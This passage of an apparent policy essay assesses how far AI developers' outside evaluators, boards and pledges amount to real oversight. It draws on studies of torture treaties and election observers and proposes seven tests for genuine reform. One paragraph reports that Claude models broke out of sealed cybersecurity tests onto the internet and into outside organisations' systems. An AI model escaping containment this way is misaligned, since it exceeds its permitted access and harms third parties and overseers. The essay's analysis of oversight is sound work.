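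The later revisions give the opposite mechanism some support. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made only minor changes to the text in early April. At the end of that month, according to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required the company to brief the trust regularly.

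This small internal reform grew out of external review. Management can no longer pick a lenient reviewer without the agreement of trustees it cannot vote out. It is unclear whether the trust has ever requested a review or rejected a reviewer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the section on external review and the appendix on competitors. In November, Amodei asked Congress to impose capability limits close to the one that Anthropic had loosened for itself in February. A company using outside reviewers to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a law that strict, unless it expected Congress to refuse.

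## What closed political systems show about outside engagement

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company expected Congress to refuse. Human rights scholars have long had the same difficulty judging dictatorships, because a government that signs a treaty against torture may mean it or may only want credit for signing. In a closed political system, people cannot easily remove their rulers or openly contest them from within. Many such states have accepted treaties and election observers while the same people stayed in power, and researchers have tracked what happened next, in some cases for decades.

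The comparison between releasing a risky AI model and torturing prisoners is only about accountability, since the acts themselves are very different. In both cases, an organisation that controls its own records lets outsiders in but keeps the decisions for itself.

### What happened after governments signed

The UN Convention Against Torture, which took effect in 1987, requires governments to outlaw torture, teach police and prison staff about the ban, and report regularly to a committee of ten experts. Two other articles are optional. Article 21 lets the committee consider complaints from other governments, and Article 22 lets it consider complaints from individuals. A government can ratify the convention without accepting either article, and the committee then has to ignore both kinds of complaint against it.

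Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women in parliament. She scored torture from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant). For regional treaties, she compared only countries that could have joined.

| Agreement | Average torture score of countries that ratified | Average of countries that did not |
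|---|---|---|
| UN Convention Against Torture | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Article 21 of that convention | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| American Torture Convention | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human Rights | 2.99 | 2.65 |
| European Torture Convention | 1.86 | 1.67 |

Countries that ratified the UN Convention against Torture tortured about as much as countries that did not. Those that accepted Article 21, which lets governments file complaints against each other, tortured much less, but probably because governments that torture little have little to fear from complaints. After Hathaway controlled for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, accepting Article 21 made no significant difference. By 2002 no government had ever filed a complaint under Article 21, and in 13 years the convention's committee had found violations in only 16 cases brought by individuals.

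Countries that ratified the main torture convention tortured more than expected in one version of Hathaway's analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant when she also controlled for each country's fixed characteristics. Across all the countries, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices. Full democracies did better with some treaties, including the genocide convention, but those that ratified the torture convention still had worse torture scores than expected.

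Hathaway argues that a government that ratifies a treaty takes on a legal duty and also declares its position to the world. If hardly anyone checks whether it fulfils the duty, the government can gain approval for ratifying without complying. Ratification may then become "a substitute for, rather than a spur to, real improvement". Earlier sections called this deflection, because the signature relieves the pressure on the government without protecting any prisoners.

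This works only because some governments keep their word. If every country that ratified went on torturing, signing would soon earn them no credit. Outsiders cannot easily tell which signatories are sincere, so all signatories get some benefit. AI developers can gain in the same way from a shared label. OpenAI, for example, calls all four of its outside groups embedded assessors, although Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy.

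A government can also sign a treaty sincerely and fail to comply. Hathaway points out that the ministers who ratify a treaty may be unable to change what police officers and soldiers do, because people and institutions become used to repression. A chief executive who promises good oversight has a similar problem if the on-call team has learned to dismiss alerts.

The evidence that ratifying treaties alone did little good is much stronger than the evidence that it made torture worse. Governments with bad records may be more likely to sign, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have signed. Hathaway could not rule out either explanation for her results.

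### Empty promises and outside contacts

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified. States that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, even after allowing for past repression, wealth, population, trade and democracy. When they also allowed for differences between years, ratification was still associated with more repression, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

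Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui say their data cannot show whether such governments use treaties as cover or were getting worse anyway. To check whether changes in reporting explained the result, they compared US State Department reports from before and after ratification of the torture convention in a random sample of 15 countries, and found no systematic increase in coverage of torture.

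Their other main finding is more hopeful. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive, and this result held in every version of the analysis. Groups such as Amnesty International publicise abuses using evidence from local activists. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui conclude that these groups provide some of the enforcement that the treaties lack, partly by holding governments to the treaties' standards.

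Each extra membership was associated with only a small improvement. In the published estimates, it took about 230 extra memberships to match the size of the deterioration associated with one extra treaty, and the average country had about 495 memberships. Governments that let their citizens join hundreds of foreign organisations may also be less repressive to begin with, and a general measure of democracy may not fully capture that. Still, contact between insiders and outsiders was associated with better conduct, while official promises were not.

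### Why a dictator who tortures would sign

Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), found that dictatorships that torture are more likely to join the Convention Against Torture than dictatorships that do not. On one of his two measures, no dictatorship without torture ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8%.

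Vreeland argues that both torture and ratification are more common where a dictator shares some power. In a one-party state, people know they will almost certainly be punished for opposition, so few try it and the regime needs less torture. If the dictator legalises other parties, some dissent becomes acceptable but the limits are unclear, so more people overstep them and the regime tortures more. In Cameroon, for instance, the average torture score under Paul Biya rose from 2.2 to 4.4 after he legalised other parties in 1992.

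Those parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one to grant. Benin and Nepal both legalised parties in 1990; Nepal ratified in 1991 and Benin in 1992. Of the 122 dictatorships Vreeland followed from 1984 to 1996, 38 ratified the convention, but only five of those accepted Articles 21 and 22, which allow complaints against a member state.

Even the five that accepted complaints included Algeria, which Hathaway lists among the ratifiers with documented, horrific abuses. A government can also follow the convention's domestic rules with little effect on torture. Egypt told the committee in 1989 that its police training institutions included the convention in their curriculum. Torture there was common from 1988 to 1994 and, on Hathaway's scale, prevalent in 1995.

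Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) also report that governments with a record of abuse are more likely to join human rights agreements, but they give a different reason for signing the torture convention. In their model, a dictator who signs and keeps torturing faces worse consequences if he loses power. Signing therefore shows opponents that he intends to hold on to power, and some of them give up. Hollyer and Rosendorff find that after a regime signs, opposition activity falls and the regime becomes less likely to collapse. In Vreeland's account, the dictator signs to placate the opposition rather than to intimidate it, but the treaty still helps him stay in power.

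According to *Divergent Incentives for Dictators*, an opposition party gives a dictator a reason to sign a treaty, while effective courts give him a reason to hesitate, because judges might later enforce it. Rulers can therefore promise most freely where breaking the promise has the fewest consequences. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which has two frameworks and kept its firmest commitment on Critical models in the one that California cannot directly penalise it for breaking.

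A promise that has little effect when it is made can have serious consequences later. Augusto Pinochet, the dictator of Chile, signed the torture convention in 1987, the year he legalised other parties, and ratified it in 1988. A decade later, British and Spanish courts used its extradition provisions to hold him. Chile had not accepted the complaints procedures in Articles 21 and 22, but that did not protect him. By then, however, he had left office, and the courts were in countries he had never controlled.

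Beth Simmons is more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argues that treaties work mainly through people inside a country, who use them to set the political agenda, bring court cases and organise. The effects are largest in countries that are partly democratic or in political transition, because people in stable democracies already have most of these rights and people in stable dictatorships have little chance to demand them. This is compatible with Hathaway's averages, since a treaty that helps in some countries and does nothing in most can easily appear to have no effect on average.

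### Election observers in Armenia

A treaty committee mostly reads what governments send it, whereas election observers go and look. *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) recounts that the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista tried to invite observers in 1958, but both the United Nations and the Organization of American States turned him down. By 2006, foreign observers were monitoring more than 80% of the world's elections. Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe and Slobodan Milošević all invited reputable observers and then faced international condemnation for fraud.

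Hyde explains why leaders who cheat still invite election observers. Governments that wanted to prove they were democratic began the practice, and others copied them because governments that looked democratic could expect more aid, investment and prestige. Once nearly everyone invited observers, refusing looked like an admission of guilt. When Iran held its 2009 election without foreign observers, politicians and newspapers around the world treated their absence as a sign of fraud. A leader who plans to cheat therefore has to choose between drawing suspicion by refusing observers and risking that they will catch him.

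Embedded evaluators could become a similar norm among AI developers. Altman matched Amodei's pledge the same day, and a company that refuses outsiders may soon have to explain why. That pressure would be useful. But as the practice spreads, the mere presence of evaluators will be less informative about any particular company.

The best evidence on what observers achieve comes from Armenia's 2003 presidential election. International observers went to polling stations chosen more or less at random, which let Hyde compare those stations with the rest. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes her finding that observers reduced the incumbent's average share of the first-round vote by 6% at the stations they visited. The incumbent, Robert Kocharian, was only 0.52% short of winning outright, so the observers may have forced the second round.

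The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* warns that the gap might not reflect fraud, because the observers' presence could have affected the vote indirectly. Hyde's later work gives this objection some support. In *Experimenting in Democracy Promotion*, she assigned observers at random during Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, which most people considered democratic. The observers still had a measurable effect on votes for the incumbent. A difference between observed and unobserved places is therefore good evidence that observers have an effect, but it does not measure how much cheating they stopped.

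Armenia's 2007 parliamentary election shows how a government can adapt to outside criticism. After widespread fraud in 2003, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) issued a damning report. *Obsolete Observers?*, in the Wilson Quarterly, summarises research by the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno, who found that in 2007 President Robert Kocharian and his allies encouraged biased media coverage and pressured government employees to campaign for them. Pro-government parties won. Simpser and Donno argue that many of these tactics do more lasting damage to a country's government than stuffing ballot boxes.

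Observers in 2003 seem to have reduced fraud at the polling stations where they were present, but by 2007 much of the manipulation took place well before election day and away from polling stations. Both findings can be right. More observers at polling stations would have done little about a biased television channel.

Governments can also invite observers who are likely to approve. After the second round of Ukraine's presidential election in November 2004, the OSCE's observers reported serious failings, while observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, endorsed the vote. When verdicts differ, a government can quote the one it prefers, and people who do not follow elections closely may conclude that the experts disagree. An AI developer with several reviewers could do the same, especially if each has a different scope.

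### Helsinki and the slow route to change

Supporters of outside engagement often point to the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe that 35 states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, signed in August 1975. The Soviet leaders mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In return, they accepted human rights provisions that no court could enforce and that they probably expected to ignore.

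In 1976 a group of dissidents in Moscow began documenting Soviet violations of the agreement, and in 1977 the signatories of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia cited it in their demands. They could say that they were only asking the government to keep its word, and Western governments had a reason to raise their cases. As Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui summarise Daniel Thomas's 2001 study of these events, the governments' commitment tended to be empty, but people outside government used it to press for change and helped to bring it about.

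Those people suffered greatly. The Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled many members of the Moscow group, which disbanded in 1982. Communist rule in Czechoslovakia lasted until 1989, when it collapsed in large part because of economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force. The Helsinki agreement probably made the opposition stronger and better known, but saying that it brought down the communist governments that signed it would overstate its effect.

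Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink set out a general model of this kind of change in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). It has five phases:

1. The government represses people, and activists get information about it to the outside world.
2. The government denies the accusations and rejects criticism as interference.
3. Under pressure, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners.
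4. It accepts the rules as valid, ratifies treaties and changes its laws.
5. It follows the rules consistently in practice.

A government can stop at any phase or go backwards. The third phase matters most here, because a concession meant to quieten critics can also give them room to organise. If domestic groups do organise and outsiders keep up the pressure, the government may find it hard to retreat. The process stalls if the concession satisfies the critics or the government jails the local organisers.

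This model places ratification in the fourth phase, when a government has begun to accept the rules, but many of the dictators in Vreeland's treaty study seem to have ratified as a tactical concession. A formal commitment is therefore an unreliable sign of how far a government has come to accept the rules.

AI developers' pledges of September 2026 look much like tactical concessions, at least in OpenAI's case. Altman promised employee-like access after a serious incident, but the contracts that followed offered less. People could still hold him to the promise. Mikita Balesni cited it inside OpenAI before his dismissal, and outside researchers have used it to criticise the contracts.

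### How far the comparison fits AI developers

An embedded evaluator resembles an invited election observer more than it resembles the bank supervisor in Amodei's comparison, because the host decides who comes and for how long, and can turn the same people away next time.

AI developers also resemble dictatorships in their secrecy. A dictatorship controls its prisons and police files, and a developer controls its logs and internal messages, so outsiders often learn about a failure only when someone inside tells them. Power is also highly concentrated at Meta and xAI.

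The comparison between AI developers and closed states also fails in several other places, mostly in the developers' favor. Developers' staff can resign and join a rival without permission, and those with rare skills can use the threat of leaving as leverage, whereas citizens of a closed state may be unable to leave at all. But staff do not always use this power for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used it to bring back the chief executive. And when worried researchers leave one by one, the company loses the people most likely to object.

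The most important difference between AI developers and closed states is that developers are subject to a government's authority. California and Delaware made OpenAI accept a committee that can halt releases, and California has since asked a court to order further changes. Human rights treaties lack comparable enforcement because other governments seldom use force or sanctions to uphold them. A developer's investors can also sue or sell their shares. The argument about government authority is weaker for developers in China, where the state is itself closed, and everywhere it depends on officials who are willing to act.

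Competition among AI developers helped to spread the pledge on embedded evaluators, but it also discourages them from pausing training, because a developer that stops can lose customers to a rival within weeks. Dictators don't face this commercial pressure when deciding whether to stop torture.

A developer in California is a fairly closed organisation inside an open society. Hathaway thinks promises mean more in democracies because courts, a free press and organised groups expose governments that break them. These institutions surround OpenAI and Anthropic, and have already had a considerable effect on them. Inside the companies, though, staff do not vote on their leaders, confidentiality rules restrict what they can publish, and a manager can dismiss a critic. The studies of dictatorships should therefore be more useful for understanding the inside of a company than its dealings with the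 law.

There are also too few developers to test any of this statistically. Hathaway had data on 166 countries over four decades, whereas embedded evaluation involves two companies and a few months. The political evidence can suggest what to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how likely Anthropic or OpenAI is to behave the same way.

The torture convention's history suggests that whether a developer admits outsiders matters less than which inconvenient terms it accepts. Transluce's right to take disputes to the SSC, like Article 21, lets someone bring a complaint to a body the managers do not fully control. Most dictatorships declined that sort of clause even when they signed the rest of the convention. OpenAI accepted one, which is a point in its favour. The convention's history is also a reason for caution, because a complaints procedure changes very little if nobody uses it.

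The Armenian case suggests that evaluators will improve what they can see and that some problems will move elsewhere. If METR can read a company's internal messages, managers may move awkward discussions to phone calls or to lawyers, whose privileged advice METR cannot see at Anthropic. No public evidence shows this has happened, and staff may change their habits without intending to hide anything. But an evaluator whose access stayed the same every year would be less and less likely to notice.

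The finding about civil society probably applies best to AI developers. Outside engagement had the most effect where people inside the system could pass on evidence and cite official promises in their own arguments. At an AI developer, those people are the employees. Six evaluators whom staff can approach freely may achieve more than a larger team that meets only employees chosen by managers. The October dismissals could also damage outside review more than any redaction.

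The timescale of these political cases is the part that applies least well to AI developers. Pinochet's signature was used against him only after a decade, and the Helsinki groups waited longer than that for their governments to fall. At roughly one major model every 110 days, an AI developer would release more than 30 in a decade. If insiders and courts could use a developer's promises only years later, they would be too late to affect most of those releases, so developers' critics have good reason to want terms that someone can enforce now.

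## How to tell genuine reform from cosmetic cooperation

Until someone can enforce a developer's promises, outsiders have to judge from its actions whether it means them. Cosmetic cooperation is engagement with outsiders that doesn't change any decisions or give anyone new power over them. It is hard to distinguish from reform at first, because both usually begin with an announcement and a respected partner.

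### What accepting a measure reveals

In this section, a serious company is one that would accept limits on its own decisions even when they cost it money, while an unserious company wants only the reputation for being serious. Both will say they are serious. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, addresses this problem, in which people can't credibly signal private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. A measure therefore distinguishes a serious company from an unserious one only if the unserious one would be less willing to take it.

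Suppose 100 companies are serious about reform and 100 are not. If 90 of the serious companies and 80 of the others would accept an easy measure, then 90 of the 170 that accept are serious, or about 53%, which is barely above the 50% we started with. If 60 of the serious companies and 10 of the others would accept a demanding measure, then 60 of the 70 that accept are serious, or about 86%.

| Measure | Serious companies that accept | Unserious companies that accept | Chance that a company is serious if it accepts | Chance if it refuses |
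|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Demanding | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A company loses much more credibility by refusing the easy measure than it would gain by accepting it, which is roughly why leaders who plan to cheat still invite election observers. Refusing the demanding measure doesn't prove bad faith, since 40 of the 100 serious companies also refuse it, perhaps because they fear losing their lead to a careless rival.

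About 15 easy measures would raise the odds that a company's reform is genuine as much as one demanding measure would, if the company decided on each independently. In practice, a company that wants a good reputation will accept all of them, so the fifteenth announcement adds very little evidence.

The 2026 calls for a pause are an example of an easy measure. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that all of these calls depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. They also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The conditions are defensible, but a company that wasn't serious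 could safely make the same offer, because it would probably never have to stop.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, incur a cost at the start, commit to costs over time, or incur an upfront cost that it may later recover. Altman made a weak commitment of the first kind when he promised employee-like access.

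Spending is a fairly weak sign of genuine reform because the leading developers have so much money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A company of their size that wasn't serious about safety could also afford $200 million a year, especially if some of the work improved products it sells. Giving someone else the power to stop a release is a stronger sign, because such a company would be much more reluctant to do it.

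### Seven tests

These tests follow from the signalling argument and from the evidence on auditors, boards and treaties:

1. Someone new holds a decision right. A measure passes if a person or body outside management can stop training, internal use or release, and management cannot overrule them.
2. Unfavourable findings reach the public. It passes if the company cannot block them and reviewers can tell readers about redactions.
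3. The reviewer can examine the company's conduct as well as its models. It passes if the reviewer can find out how staff and managers handled alerts, incidents and release decisions.
4. Staff may speak freely. It passes if any employee can talk to the reviewer without permission and a written policy protects those who do.
5. The measure is costly to reverse. It passes if the company needs someone else's consent to withdraw it, or would face a legal penalty.
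6. The measure has survived a conflict with revenue. It passes if there is a documented case in which it cost the company sales or a long delay and stayed in force.
7. The company has kept its promises as first worded. It passes if the company's conduct matches its original public statement, or goes further.

Some of these tests would mislead on their own. A company that promises very little will easily keep its word, and a badly designed committee can be as hard to remove as a good one. A measure can also be useful without passing any of them, as Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be.

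### Six measures compared

The table applies the tests to the public record as of the end of November 2026. "Published safety cases" covers Google DeepMind's case about scheming and Anthropic's risk reports.

| Test | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's embedded scheme | OpenAI's embedded scheme | Published safety cases | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decision right | Yes, over releases | Partly | No | No | No | No |
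| Unfavourable findings | No | No | Yes for METR, no for SecureBio | Partly | Yes | No |
| Company's conduct | Partly | Partly | Yes for METR, with exclusions | No | No | Partly |
| Staff may speak | Not known | Not known | Yes for METR, on paper | No | Not known | Not known |
| Costly to reverse | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Survived a conflict with revenue | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
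| Promises as first worded | Partly | Not known | Mostly | No | Not known | Not known |

OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's embedded scheme have nearly opposite strengths. The SSC can halt a release, but the public learned of its two formal delays only because its chair had to testify in court. METR can see a great deal at Anthropic and publish its conclusions, but it cannot stop anything. OpenAI could improve by giving its assessors the terms METR has at Anthropic, and Anthropic could improve by giving a board committee an explicit right to halt training and releases.

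The SSC's two clear passes are little evidence of OpenAI's motives, because the attorneys general made the committee's powers a condition of the restructuring, and a company would have accepted them whether or not it was serious. The SSC may still be a good safeguard, since a veto works whatever the company's motives were. Anthropic offered its embedded scheme voluntarily, which is some evidence of good faith, but the scheme is a weaker safeguard because Anthropic could also choose to end it.

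OpenAI deserves some of the same credit. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to sign agreements with its four assessors. That is legally true, but OpenAI was under a state investigation at the time and had just signed the accord.

Anthropic passes the test on staff, but so far only on paper. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Its whistleblowing policy also protects reports to outside safety organisations. Neither measure will be proven in practice until an employee has given METR bad news about a manager and kept their job.

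Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, then got into the systems of outside organisations. By early October, METR was investigating these incidents, Tom's Guide reports. If METR criticised how Anthropic's managers handled them and the company let it publish the details, that would be much better evidence of genuine reform than the contract alone.

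The passes in Anthropic's column apply to METR but not to the company's other evaluators. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, would not meet that standard.

OpenAI's scheme fails the last test because the contracts fall short of Altman's September pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the contracts as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention the pledge, so the company judged itself by the easier promise. OpenAI may still deepen the access, and if it does, this assessment should change.

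OpenAI seems to have partly kept its promises about its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It filled the required Foundation-only seat early but appears to have missed the deadline for its annual public report. Outsiders cannot check whether the promises about Anthropic's trust have been kept, because the trust agreement is not public.

Anthropic would do worse if the table included pledges to pause. It loosened its pledge in February, and the Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided theirs, so all four would fail the last test on this pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the Institute's reviewers calling the weakening of these pledges "moving the goalposts".

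Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hardly appear in the table because they have fewer measures to assess, which should not count in their favour. The Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's defines no decision-making authority. On that evidence, none of the three would pass the first test.

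The row on revenue is the most informative, even though every entry is "not known". More detail on Kolter's two delays could change the SSC's entry to a pass. It is too early to expect an example from the accord or either embedded scheme. Anthropic's trust is older, so its lack of a known example is slightly more worrying.

The tests on decision rights, reversal and revenue deserve the most weight, because a company that isn't serious about reform would find them hardest to pass voluntarily. Adding up the passes would be a mistake, since a company could pass several tests by publishing documents and letting reviewers in while keeping every decision for itself.

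### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Institute's Summer 2026 index, the broadest recent attempt to compare how developers behave, uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered public documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers, and seven outside experts assigned letter grades based on this evidence. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged the grades.

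For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The order fits the table above reasonably well, since Anthropic and OpenAI have the most developed structures.

But these grades are a poor guide to who can stop a model. Only one of the four indicators in this area covers a company's structure and mandate; the other three cover whistleblowing. Anthropic's B could mostly reflect either its trust or its whistleblowing policy, and readers cannot tell which because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

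One indicator in the index goes beyond written policies and covers each company's record on whistleblowing. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The tests call for this kind of comparison, but it depends on journalists or employees having exposed the problem.

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. When a company publishes almost nothing, reviewers have to decide how to interpret that. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. There would also be no reports if staff were too frightened to complain.

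The index also rewards engagement with the Institute itself. Its information-sharing indicators include whether a company completed the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The Institute campaigns on these issues, so critics might reasonably discount those two indicators, but they don't count towards the governance grades.

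Because the evidence stops in early June, OpenAI's C reflects none of the events that would now matter most to its grade.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included no way to check whether the companies kept them.

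In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

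The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members may take safety more seriously, but most are also large companies with plenty of staff to write policies and reports, and the guidance the Forum publishes may also help.

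OpenAI and Anthropic failed the indicator closest to internal governance, which measured whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. These teams often deal with everyday abuse rather than catastrophic risk, so the result is only loosely relevant to who can stop a dangerous model. Still, it shows that a company can get a high total score without publishing much about who holds power inside it.

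The scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its models very well but published nothing about it would get a zero for security, while one that described mediocre protections could get a point. The researchers acknowledge this and note that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. They argue that scoring disclosure is fair because the companies made their promises in public. That is a good argument for holding companies accountable, but the scores still aren't evidence of what the companies did internally.

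Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium. Commitments on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though the researchers thought that encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation.

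The scoring was somewhat uncertain. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, which the paper calls substantial, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The paper also gives two averages for securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model), 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the summary but full marks in the detailed table. Both figures are low, so the error does not change the conclusion that companies disclosed little about security.

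The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 would get the same credit as one that began testing because of its promise. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did to meet each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

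For the six companies that signed the White House Accord, that date would be 29 March 2027. The accord has no provision for public reporting. A voluntary report would still be the company's own account, but it could include facts that outsiders could check, such as the auditor's name, the date the board committee first met, and any release the committee delayed.
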